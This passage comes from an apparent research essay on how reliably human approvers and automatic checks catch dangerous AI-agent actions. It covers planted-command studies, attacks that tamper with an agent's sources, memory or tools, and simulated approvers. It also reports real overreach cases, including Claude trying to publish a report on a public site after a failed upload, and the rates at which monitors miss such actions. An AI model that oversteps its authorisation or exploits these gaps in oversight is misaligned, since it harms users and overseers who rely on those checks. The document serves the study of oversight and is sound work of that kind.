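Even with reliable labels, the rate may change because the cases changed. Chrome users clicked through 11.2% to 24.9% of malware warnings, depending on the week. Akhawe and Felt suspected that the variation came from the contents of the malware list. If a well-known site accidentally loaded an ad from a malicious address, Chrome warned users about the whole page, and users who trusted the site might not believe the warning.

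Technical skill didn't reliably make people more cautious, which matters for a gate that depends on developers. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, but they were more cautious than Windows users with Chrome's malware warnings.

Firefox's SSL warning had a click-through rate of 33% in the field, compared with 55% to 80% in two earlier laboratory experiments with a slightly older version. In one of those experiments, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Changes to the warning's wording may also explain some of the gap.

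### Does a quick yes mean that nobody read the request?

Decision times seem to show attention more directly. Of the people who clicked through Chrome's SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back had decided within 3.5 seconds. People also decided fastest on the most common type of error and clicked through it most often. Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of warning fatigue.

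But 1.5 seconds is enough to recognise a warning seen on the same site yesterday. In 21.3% of cases where Firefox users opened the dialog for making an exception, they also unticked a box that would have made the exception permanent, which suggests some thought.

To look for fatigue within a session, an analyst can compare early and late decisions. The requests need to be of the same kind, because an agent may read files at the start of a session and change them at the end. People who sit through long sessions may also differ from those who stop early, so it is best to compare each person's late decisions with their own early ones.

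Brain scans make fading attention more plausible. Anderson and colleagues had found a steep drop in visual processing by the second viewing of a warning. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 young adults 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, six times each. Activity in visual areas kept falling over the six viewings for both kinds of image. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) found that habituation persisted across a working week. *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2014) concluded that habituation is a natural result of how the brain works and has little to do with carelessness.

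However, the people in the 2020 study only had to say whether each image was common or uncommon in their experience, so they had no decision to get wrong. It may be efficient to look less closely at a picture after seeing it five times. The danger at a permission gate is that approvers will look less closely at a new command because it appears in the same familiar box.

Habituation also seems to explain only part of what people do. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Reeder et al., 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. People's reasons for proceeding or turning back varied with the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated.

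Developers describe a similar mixture. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed and 21% said they approved by default. Most looked harder at certain requests, with 77% doing so for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges and 64% for unexpected ones. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". Another described reading nothing when they had three hours to deliver something.

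About half of the survey respondents check the agent's work after it finishes, so they may still catch a mistake after approving a request. Checking afterward is reasonable for edits that are easy to undo, but it comes too late to stop a password from leaking.

People probably flatter themselves in these accounts of their own behaviour. An analyst could check the accounts by sorting a log by type of action. If people read selectively, they should take longer over deletions than over requests to read a file, and refuse deletions more often. Approving both equally fast and equally often would be much better evidence of inattention than an overall approval rate of 97%. Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns from past approvals, because a long run of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a lasting preference.

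### When ignoring warnings makes sense

People may also have good reasons not to read. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argues that users who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours, the average loss per user is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. A precaution that takes each user longer than that wastes more time than the attack, even if it works perfectly. As far as Herley could determine, every certificate error that users saw at the time was a false alarm.

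The same calculation applies to permission prompts. A developer who spends ten seconds on each of 100 prompts a day loses about 17 minutes, or roughly 70 hours over 250 working days. Reading them all saves time only if it prevents mistakes that would waste more than 70 hours a year. It probably doesn't on a small project with good backups, but if an agent can change a company's main database, one bad approval could waste more time than that.

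The answer also depends on who bears the losses. Herley notes that banks absorb almost all the losses from online fraud, so their customers have little reason to take precautions. Similarly, when a developer approves the deletion of a shared database, much of the harm falls on colleagues and customers. Skipping the prompts can therefore be rational for the approver even when it leaves the organisation worse off.

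None of this justifies ignoring every prompt. Reading only the requests that could do lasting damage takes far less time than reading every request, and many of the practitioners say they do something like that. This works only if the prompt makes those requests easy to recognise.

### Comparing harm under manual and automatic approval

Logs can also record what happened after the decision. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

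Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and the post does not report how often sessions were flagged in each mode. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones, the published percentages would mean 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 automatic ones. Auto mode would then have the worse record. The session and flag counts are invented, but the published figures don't rule them out.

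Users had also chosen their own mode, which could bias the comparison between auto and manual sessions in either direction. In March, Anthropic had warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, manual sessions involved more of the systems where severe damage is possible. But people may also give auto mode longer tasks, with more chances for something to go wrong. And since standing rules can let an action through without a prompt, users may never have been asked to approve some of the actions that caused harm in manual sessions.

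The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode is safer, and even weaker evidence of how much safer. Randomly assigning users to a mode would remove most of these problems. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users from 14 August, so the second-best option is to compare all of those users' sessions before and after the change, whichever mode they used.

### Why the catch rate is missing

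To calculate a catch rate from a log, someone has to find the dangerous requests, including those that people approved without noticing the danger. Harm discovered later reveals only some of these.

Anthropic has collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code went beyond what an employee had authorised. In each case, either the employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The collection is useful for testing software, and the classifier behind auto mode missed 17% of the cases. But it can't show how many such actions employees catch, since some cases were included because an employee caught them and any that everybody missed are absent.

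Experts could instead label a random sample of past requests. If one request in 500 were dangerous, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two. Showing a miss rate below 5% would take about 60 dangerous requests, even if approvers caught them all, so the experts would have to label about 30,000 requests. They would also disagree about some of the labels. It is far quicker to plant requests already known to be dangerous, as Anthropic did in a separate experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

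## Planting a dangerous request in a controlled study

A researcher who writes the dangerous request knows in advance that it should be rejected, so every approval counts as a miss. The drawback is that the work is staged, and most of the design effort goes into getting people to treat the seeded case, a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as they would treat a real one.

### The procedure

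For a permission gate, a basic study looks like this:

1. Participants get a believable job to do with the agent, such as adding a feature to a program.
2. The agent sends them the ordinary requests that the job produces.
3. At a point chosen at random, the researchers replace one ordinary request with a dangerous one.
4. Nothing in the recruitment, instructions or setting reveals that the study is about approvals.
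5. Approving the seeded request does no harm.
6. The researchers record the decision, ask the participant about it, and only then explain the deception.

In real work, a prompt interrupts something the person wants to finish. A study that asks people only to judge requests removes that competition for their attention, so participants should also have a job to do. But the job must not depend on approving the dangerous request. Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, found this fault in a study of online banking. Participants had to log in to complete their tasks, so anyone who withheld a password from a suspicious page failed. Patrick notes that people in experiments tend to guess what the researcher wants and supply it, take assigned tasks very seriously, and obey whoever seems to be in charge, all of which would have pushed them to log in. Patrick suggested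 a main task such as drawing up an investment plan, in which logging in to the bank is a minor step. In a study of a permission gate, participants should likewise be able to refuse the planted command and still finish the job.

Ordinary requests create the repetition that dulls attention, and they keep dangerous requests rare. People who see many violations, as the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did, may start looking for them. Researchers can measure the false alarm rate only from ordinary requests, so they should record every refusal, not just the response to the planted request.

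Each person should get only one seeded case, because noticing one can change how people treat everything after it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted hidden defects in code that an agent wrote for 36 programmers. The programmers fixed 10 of 36 defects (28%) in the first round. After seeing their results, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but one participant said the results suggested that "there might be a trap". A study with one case per person needs hundreds of participants, but their answers are independent of each other.

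Placing the dangerous request at a random point in the session lets researchers compare attention early and late. They should choose that point before the session starts and count the participants who finish before reaching it.

Participants have to consent, which makes it harder to hide the study's purpose. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007), the banking study that Patrick criticised, shows one way to handle this. Its consent form told customers that the researchers would observe their actions, but didn't mention that the study was about passwords. The researchers also allowed themselves to deceive people only into believing that they were less secure than they really were. Their software hid the signs of an encrypted connection to the bank while keeping the connection encrypted, and it never recorded a password. At a permission gate, the simplest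 equivalent is to change the text of the prompt and leave the underlying action unchanged.

When the session ends, the researchers should first ask neutral questions, such as what the participant thought the command would do, since someone may have refused it just because it looked slow. They can also ask what the participant thought the study was about, to identify people who guessed its purpose. They should debrief participants last. Schechter and colleagues told participants the purpose of the study, the signs of attack they had staged and the precautions they had taken, and explained how to avoid real attacks of that kind.

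It also helps to show the seeded commands to a separate group of similar people and ask them directly whether each one is dangerous. If only 60% recognise the danger when they are looking for it, inattention cannot explain all the misses in the main study.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 followed much of this procedure. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did not run it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, its automatic check,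 on the same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands and auto mode blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
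| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands (95% interval about 11.6% to 15.8%), and auto mode caught 89.0%. If either could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%: 137 caught by both, 800 by auto mode alone, and 6 by testers alone. Adding a person to the automatic check would have raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points.

One reason is that the testers rarely refused anything. Even if their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, for a combined catch rate of 90.5%. They actually caught 6, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that the commands auto mode missed also looked more innocent to people.

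If auto mode had only decided when to show a prompt, and the person had made the final decision, together they would have stopped only the 137 commands (13%) that both caught. People might review a prompt more carefully if they knew that a check had raised it, but they would need to be much more careful for this arrangement to match auto mode alone.

The interval around 13.6% accounts for chance in who took part but not for the choice of commands. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one unusually obvious or obscure command could shift both catch rates. Auto mode targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so a command that researchers consider clearly dangerous is likely to be the kind it handles best. Auto mode did somewhat worse on the real cases of overreach that Anthropic had collected.

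### Fatigue, stakes and false alarms

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Habituation is an obvious explanation for the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the seeded prompt. If it didn't, the people who saw the command late may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster or by having tasks that produced more prompts. Anthropic also doesn't report group sizes. If 100 people saw the command late, five refusals would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

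Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless prompts, so the published figures don't show whether the testers' d′ (ability to tell dangerous from harmless) fell or they became more inclined to approve every prompt. Suppose testers refused 3% of harmless prompts early on, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts in general. Their d′ would then have been about 0.9. If they were still refusing 3% of harmless prompts late in the session, their d′ would have dropped to about 0.2, close to guessing. If they were refusing only 0.5% by then, their d′ would not have changed.

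The missing false alarm rate also makes the overall result harder to interpret. The testers' d′ was about 0.8 if they refused 3% of harmless prompts across the whole study, but below 0.2 if they refused 10%. In the second case, they refused dangerous prompts only slightly more often than harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't give a false alarm rate for auto mode in this experiment either. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but that figure includes both justified blocks and false alarms.

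The testers were also working in a codebase that wasn't theirs. Unlike a developer who approves a destructive command at work, they didn't risk losing a week of their own work and having to explain it to colleagues. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nobody would let a paid participant do real damage, or that it hardly mattered what happened to a test environment. They also lacked a developer's knowledge of which files are valuable and which are disposable. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Asking them afterwards why they approved would have helped to distinguish carelessness from a reasonable guess about the setting.

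Anthropic's commercial interest in auto mode could have biased this result too. The vendor's role in recording decisions left less room for bias in the scoring, but bias could still have affected which commands were chosen and which figures were published. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, found it easy to believe that constant approvals wear people out, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

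These weaknesses make 13.6% a poor estimate of what developers catch in their own projects. They cast less doubt on the ranking, because the testers would have had to refuse more than six times as many commands to match auto mode.

### Planting other kinds of failure

A dangerous command is easy to spot for someone who reads the prompt. Many agent failures are less visible, and three other studies planted some of those.

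Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, built a simulated workplace in which an attacker had tampered with what the agent read, what it remembered or the tools it used. Their 303 participants each worked through three of nine scenarios, such as choosing a job candidate or preparing a medical report, and the agent gave them skewed results or leaked private information. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each programmer six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but broke a written requirement in the other two. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had 22 people supervise Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites by clicking and typing. Each website contained one of 16 manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data.

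| Study | What the researchers planted | What counted as a catch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command per person | Refusing it | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Li and colleagues | Three deceptions per person, carried out through the agent | Saying afterwards that something seemed unusual | 8.6% with a one-time disclaimer; 14.1% overall |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Two silent defects per person in the agent's code | Fixing the defect | 28 of 71 (39%) |
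| Tang and colleagues | 16 manipulative website designs | Avoiding the manipulation while supervising | 25% to 100%, depending on the design |

The percentages are not comparable, mainly because each study counted something different as a catch. Li and colleagues' 8.6% measures noticing. After the tasks, they asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure". Only 2.7% could correctly describe what had gone wrong. In some scenarios the agent had already leaked the information by then, so the user had no opportunity to refuse.

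The 8.6% also covers only the people who saw a single disclaimer at the start. The figure was 20% among those who saw a reminder beside every response and 25% among those who got an interrupting alert when the output looked suspicious. The paper gives two different sizes for the disclaimer group, 101 people in the description of the method and 183 in the results. It also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, so the lower percentages probably refer to individual encounters, of which each person had three.

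People can notice manipulation less often but avoid it more often. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They reported noticing no manipulation in 59% of the tasks they did themselves and 66% of those they supervised. But averaged over the 16 designs, they avoided the manipulation 85% of the time when supervising, compared with 72% when working alone. They often stopped the agent because it had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, without having spotted the manipulation. If the study had measured only what participants noticed, supervision would have appeared to make things worse.

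But much of this success is due to the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, where the result depends most on the person, supervisors avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. The rate for supervisors ranged from 82% for a confusingly worded question to 25% for a site that made an optional registration look compulsory. Only about ten people faced each design in each condition, so these figures are rough. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a decline in 2.

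A study that measures what a human approver adds also has to run the agent on the same cases without the person. Tang and colleagues came close to this in their earlier phase, but they reported the supervised results without subtracting what Operator avoided on its own.

None of these designs fully measures false alarms. Every task in the studies by Li and by Tang contained something manipulative or deceptive, so a person who distrusted everything would have scored perfectly. Tang and colleagues' participants could also skip a task without penalty, whereas skipping one at work means the purchase or booking does not get made. The design used by Dissanayake and colleagues captures false alarms better because a third of the tasks contained correct code, so an analyst can count how often people "repair" code that already works.

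### Following a miss to its cause

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded what the programmers did before they accepted defective code. Their instructions had warned that the automatic check covered only basic functions, and most people took the hint and looked further. What they did next often had nothing to do with the fault:

| Stage reached | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
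| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Programmers fixed two more defects without going through all these stages, which makes 28.)

The largest loss comes between the first two rows. In 23 cases the programmer reran an example they already had, or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. One task required adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. Training programmers to "check more carefully" would not fix this, since nearly all of them were checking something. In five other cases the evidence of the defect was on the screen and the programmer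 misread it.

Programmers who missed a defect seldom suspected it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79%), and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so self-reported confidence is a poor substitute for seeded cases. Time was more informative. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so a short session is only a reason to look closer.

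The catch rate also depended heavily on which defect the researchers had planted. Programmers fixed 75% of the defects in the charges task but only 8% of those in a task called Conflicts, a gap that the pilot had not revealed. Replacing one task with another could have moved the 39% average several points in either direction. Researchers should therefore report results for each planted case separately. They should also choose cases that resemble the failures they expect in practice, because unusually obvious dangers would overstate how well the approval step works and unusually obscure ones would understate it.

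The studies disagree about whether expertise helps. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Li and colleagues report the opposite. In their disclaimer group, technical professionals noticed 6.8% of deceptions and other users 9.6%. They call this the "expert's paradox", but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The tasks also differed. Knowing Python helps a person find faults in Python code, but it probably helps less with noticing that somebody has tampered with an agent's sources.

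### Does behaviour in a study carry over to work?

People in all of these studies handled somebody else's code, money or data. Schechter and colleagues tested how much that matters. They recruited 67 customers of one bank, most of them students, and assigned them to three groups. One group played a doctor doing online banking with a test account. Another played the same doctor but read an extra paragraph saying that the doctor wanted to keep the password safe. The third group used their own accounts.

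Everyone then met three increasingly obvious signs that the login page might be fake. The researchers removed the browser's signs of a secure connection, then the personal picture that the bank displayed to prove its identity, and finally replaced the page with a full-screen warning that recommended leaving. These are the people who entered their passwords even after the warning:

| Group | Logged in despite the warning |
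|---|---|
| Role-playing, no mention of security | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Role-playing, told to value security | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Using their own account | 8 of 22 (36%) |

In total, 22 of 35 role-players (63%) logged in, compared with 36% of those with their own money at risk. The difference was statistically significant in a test that took all three signs into account (p = 0.037). But the result depends on including the role-players who were told to value security and who, oddly, behaved least securely. Compared with only the 18 ordinary role-players, the own-account group was not significantly more careful (p = 0.184). The researchers also excluded three own-account participants who said they had entered their passwords but whose entries the software had not recorded. Depending on how those three are counted, the own-account figure could be as low as 32% or as high as 44%.

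Risking their own accounts made little difference to customers when the sign was easy to overlook. All 27 own-account customers whose responses the researchers could verify logged in without the signs of a secure connection, and 23 of 25 did so without their personal picture. Personal stakes can make people take a warning more seriously, but only if they notice it. The same may be true of permission prompts. A developer working on a live database will probably think harder about a deletion request if they read it, but will approve it as quickly as anyone else if they don't.

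The odds of withholding a password after the warning were about three times as high for people using their own accounts as for role-players. If real stakes also tripled the odds of refusing a dangerous command, the testers' catch rate in Anthropic's study would rise from 13.6% to about 32%, and they would still miss about two-thirds of the commands. This is a rough calculation, and nobody has shown that the ratio carries over from bank customers in 2007 to developers using agents.

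Telling participants to imagine high stakes does not seem to be an adequate substitute for real stakes. The instruction to value security had no measurable effect on Schechter and colleagues' role-players. Participants in Li and colleagues' study rated the medical scenario the most serious of the nine, yet noticed only 7.3% of the deceptions in it. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and deserved less effort than real ones.

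Research on browser warnings also suggests that laboratories make people look more careless than they are. In two laboratory experiments, one of them reported in *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009), people clicked through Firefox's warning about a site's identity far more often than Akhawe and Felt later found in real use. The browser versions and the sites people were trying to reach also differed, so the laboratory setting is only one possible cause of the gap.

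Other features of a study have the opposite effect. Participants know that somebody is watching, and they may work out what the study is for. They also do not face the pressures that make people hurry. Schechter and colleagues point out that a customer with a bill due today has a stronger reason to log in than a student earning $25. A developer facing a deadline has a similar reason to approve whatever the agent asks. Recruitment can also distort the sample. Three people refused to take part in the banking study because they worried about their private data, and Patrick suspected that some of the five who said they had forgotten their login details were making excuses. If so, the study lost some of its most cautious customers before it began.

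A study of agents could restore some of the missing stakes by letting developers work on a copy of their own project. They would know which files matter and would care about the result, while the original stayed safe. The rule that Schechter and colleagues followed would permit this, because participants would believe that more was at risk than really was. The researchers could also compare participants' responses to ordinary prompts with logs from live use. If their approval rate is far from the 97% that Anthropic reports for its users, or they take much longer to answer, their response to the planted request is unlikely to be typical either.

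Role-playing is less of a problem when the aim is to compare two versions of a gate. Schechter and colleagues consider it useful for this, as long as every group plays the same part. An unrealistic setting may lower the catch rate for both versions and still show which is better, but only if it affects both about equally. For example, an alert that works by making people worry about their own data will look weaker than it is when the data belongs to an imaginary doctor.

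## Replacing the approver with a simulation

A study that plants one dangerous request per person needs hundreds of people to test one version of a gate. A simulated approver, a program that stands in for the person, can answer thousands of requests overnight. The simplest ones follow a fixed rule, such as refusing everything, and aren't meant to resemble a person. Others use a formula for how an approver's reliability falls as requests pile up, or a language model told to behave like a user. Testers can trust a fixed rule without data on how people behave, but a catch rate from a fatigue formula or a language model means little until someone has compared it with human decisions.

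### Fixed rules

Inspect, a framework for testing AI models from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes an approver that gives the same answer to every request. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, the answer can be to approve the request, reject it, pass it to another approver or end the run.

To check whether refusals take effect, testers can use a simulated approver that always refuses. They start harmless imitations of dangerous actions and look for any that still go through. In the earlier four-step example, 90% of dangerous actions triggered a request and 95% of refusals took effect, so this approver would stop 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of dangerous actions, which is the most any approver could stop.

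In one mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the agent proposes a single command that runs a script. Inspect's approval rules cover that command, but not the calls the script makes to tools outside the sandbox, if the tester has enabled such calls. When an agent runs its own tools, Inspect can also log a call as permitted even though the call never ran. This can happen when the approver rejects another call in the same response. Testers should therefore check the files, messages and accounts that the action would have changed.

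A simulated approver that approves every action shows how much harm the agent does when nobody intervenes, which is the baseline for measuring how much harm a human approver prevents. A simulated approver that refuses at random, at the same rate as the real approvers, has a d′ of zero. If the real approvers stop no more dangerous actions than the random one, their refusals are no better than chance.

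A simulated approver with fixed rules can also show what an agent does after a refusal. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a Codex feature in which an automatic reviewer answers requests in the user's place. After a refusal, the agent is instructed to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask the user, but it might not follow those instructions. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. An agent could react to a refusal in the same way.

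A simulated approver that refuses every request may end the test too soon. Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Inspect stops some agents after three rejected responses in a row. To watch an agent for longer, testers can refuse only the seeded request and approve the rest.

Real approvers are also sometimes unavailable, and a simulation can reproduce this. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a test environment whose simulated user sleeps, and requests that arrive during those hours get no decision. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, answered every message after the first with a fixed statement that the user was unavailable, and the agents' performance fell significantly. In a test of human approval, the number to record would be how often the agent went ahead without an answer.

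### Turan's formula for fatigue

A fixed rule treats the five-hundredth request like the first. To study the effect of volume, testers need a formula like the one behind Turan's tiring reviewer, whose reliability (the chance of stopping a dangerous action) depends on how many requests came before:

r(load) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, which was 25 in the version described earlier. With C = 25, reliability is 0.6 at a load of 45 and falls to its minimum of 0.2 at a load of 65.

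An automatic guard gives each of 125 actions a risk score, passes those above a threshold to the reviewer and lets the rest go ahead. A dangerous action gets through if the guard fails to pass it on or the reviewer misses it. A lower threshold reduces the guard's misses but tires the reviewer. Turan tried a range of thresholds for three capacities:

| Capacity (C) | Share of actions passed on at the best threshold | Dangerous actions let through at that threshold | Dangerous actions let through when the guard passes on everything |
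|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan's set contains 83 dangerous actions. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops about 48 of them at the best threshold and about 36 when the guard sends everything to the reviewer.

This result depends on the assumed curve. While reliability is falling, each extra request lowers the approver's reliability on every later request by two percentage points, so a harmless request followed by 20 dangerous ones reduces the expected number of catches by 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. If reliability were constant, whether at 90% or 10%, extra requests would not lower the number of catches, and passing every request to the approver would always be safest. Turan acknowledges this dependence and calls for a study that fits the curve to real people.

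Turan's simulation assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but people in tests have not been. Even when exhausted, the simulated reviewer does better (20%) than Anthropic's paid testers did early in a session (about 17%). Turan acknowledges that the assumption is optimistic and that real reviewers would let through a larger share of dangerous actions.

The threshold matters less when the reviewer's starting reliability is more realistic. Only the reviewer stops actions in this model, so multiplying reliability by 0.17 throughout also multiplies the catches by 0.17. With a capacity of 25, about 90% of dangerous actions would then get through at the best threshold, and about 93% if the guard sent everything to the reviewer. The best threshold stays the same, but its advantage shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than 3. An organisation with approvers that unreliable would gain little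 from adjusting the volume of requests.

Testers also have to choose the shape of the curve. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses one in which performance first improves as the person warms up, then declines along an S-shaped path and recovers overnight. Under that curve, an approver who gets only a few requests a day may never reach full reliability. Turan's formula has no warm-up or recovery, so taking a break doesn't restore the simulated approver's reliability.

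The formula also omits the reviewer's false alarms, so it cannot give a d′. Its result depends on the order of the actions. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, the formula would let through about 51% of them when the guard passed everything on to the reviewer. The published figure is 57%, so the dangerous actions probably tended to come late. Averaging the results over many shuffles of the list would remove the effect of any one order.

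A formula can still show which conclusions depend on the unknowns. As capacity rose from 10 to 50, the best share to pass on rose only from 64% to 72%, while the share of dangerous actions let through at that setting fell from 56% to 22%. Advice about roughly how much to pass on therefore depends less on capacity than a forecast of the catch rate does. Testers can also use such a formula to estimate how much an attacker might gain by overloading the approver.

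### Reviewers played by a language model

Turan's three language-model reviewers reached a kappa of 0.52 when they labelled the 125 actions. Kappa discounts the agreement that reviewers would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if they assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. If that were 40%, a kappa of 0.52 would mean that the reviewers agreed on about 71% of actions, since 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.60 = 0.712.

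The pragmatic reviewer caused most of the disagreement among the three reviewers. Kappa was 0.42 between the pragmatic and cautious reviewers, 0.47 between the pragmatic reviewer and the one who was strict about compliance, and 0.71 between the cautious and strict reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe.

Turan concludes that there is no single correct label for how risky an action is. That may be true, but the instructions gave the reviewers different attitudes to risk, so some disagreement was built in, and a different set of attitudes would have produced a different kappa.

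Language models are more useful for testing conversation between an agent and its approver, because people don't always answer a request with a clear yes or no. An approver might write "fine if it's the test server" or answer only one of two questions. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that have to consult a simulated user, found that some agents invented missing information instead of asking for it. Others asked questions too vague for the user to answer, or asked several at once and matched the answers to the wrong questions. At an approval gate, an agent that mismatched answers this way could treat permission for one action as permission for another.

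Testers can make the simulated user difficult on purpose. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes simulated users who wander off the subject, ask for services the agent can't provide, or lose patience when it fails or takes too long. If an agent mistakes an irritated reply for consent, that fault is worth fixing even if such replies are rare.

In these tests, fixed rules can make the approver's decision, with a language model used only to put it into words. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* describes an environment that works this way. Its rules determine whether the user approves, declines or defers, and it checks the agent's actions against the recorded decision, so a carelessly worded reply cannot grant extra permission. However, the rules also determine the catch rate. To predict the catch rate of real approvers, the model would have to make the decisions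 as people do.

### How closely language models imitate people

Researchers often check a simulated user by reading its replies. In *AppWorld-UL*, reviewers judged only 4 of 312 replies wrong (1.3%). That is good evidence that a person could have given those replies, but it doesn't show how often people would. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, states that its pass rates apply only to a cooperative user, which is how its simulated user is instructed to behave.

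*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people on the same tasks. 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, and 31 language models then took the same role. Six measures of how closely the customers' behavior matched were combined into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best model scored 76.0. The models were too polite and too uniform, and gave all their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course without complaint where people would object. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones.

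That last habit is worrying in a simulated approver, whose job is to object. But a high score on the index doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of outcomes. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and GPT-4o 71.2, yet GPT-5.1's error in predicting how often the agent would succeed was nearly twice as large (0.172 against 0.096). The groups of people differed from each other by 0.081, so GPT-4o's error was close to the normal variation between groups, even though it sounded much less like a person.

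The errors also vary in direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with people in four countries. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix the errors. Changing the model that played the user shifted the agents' success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

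*More convincing personas*

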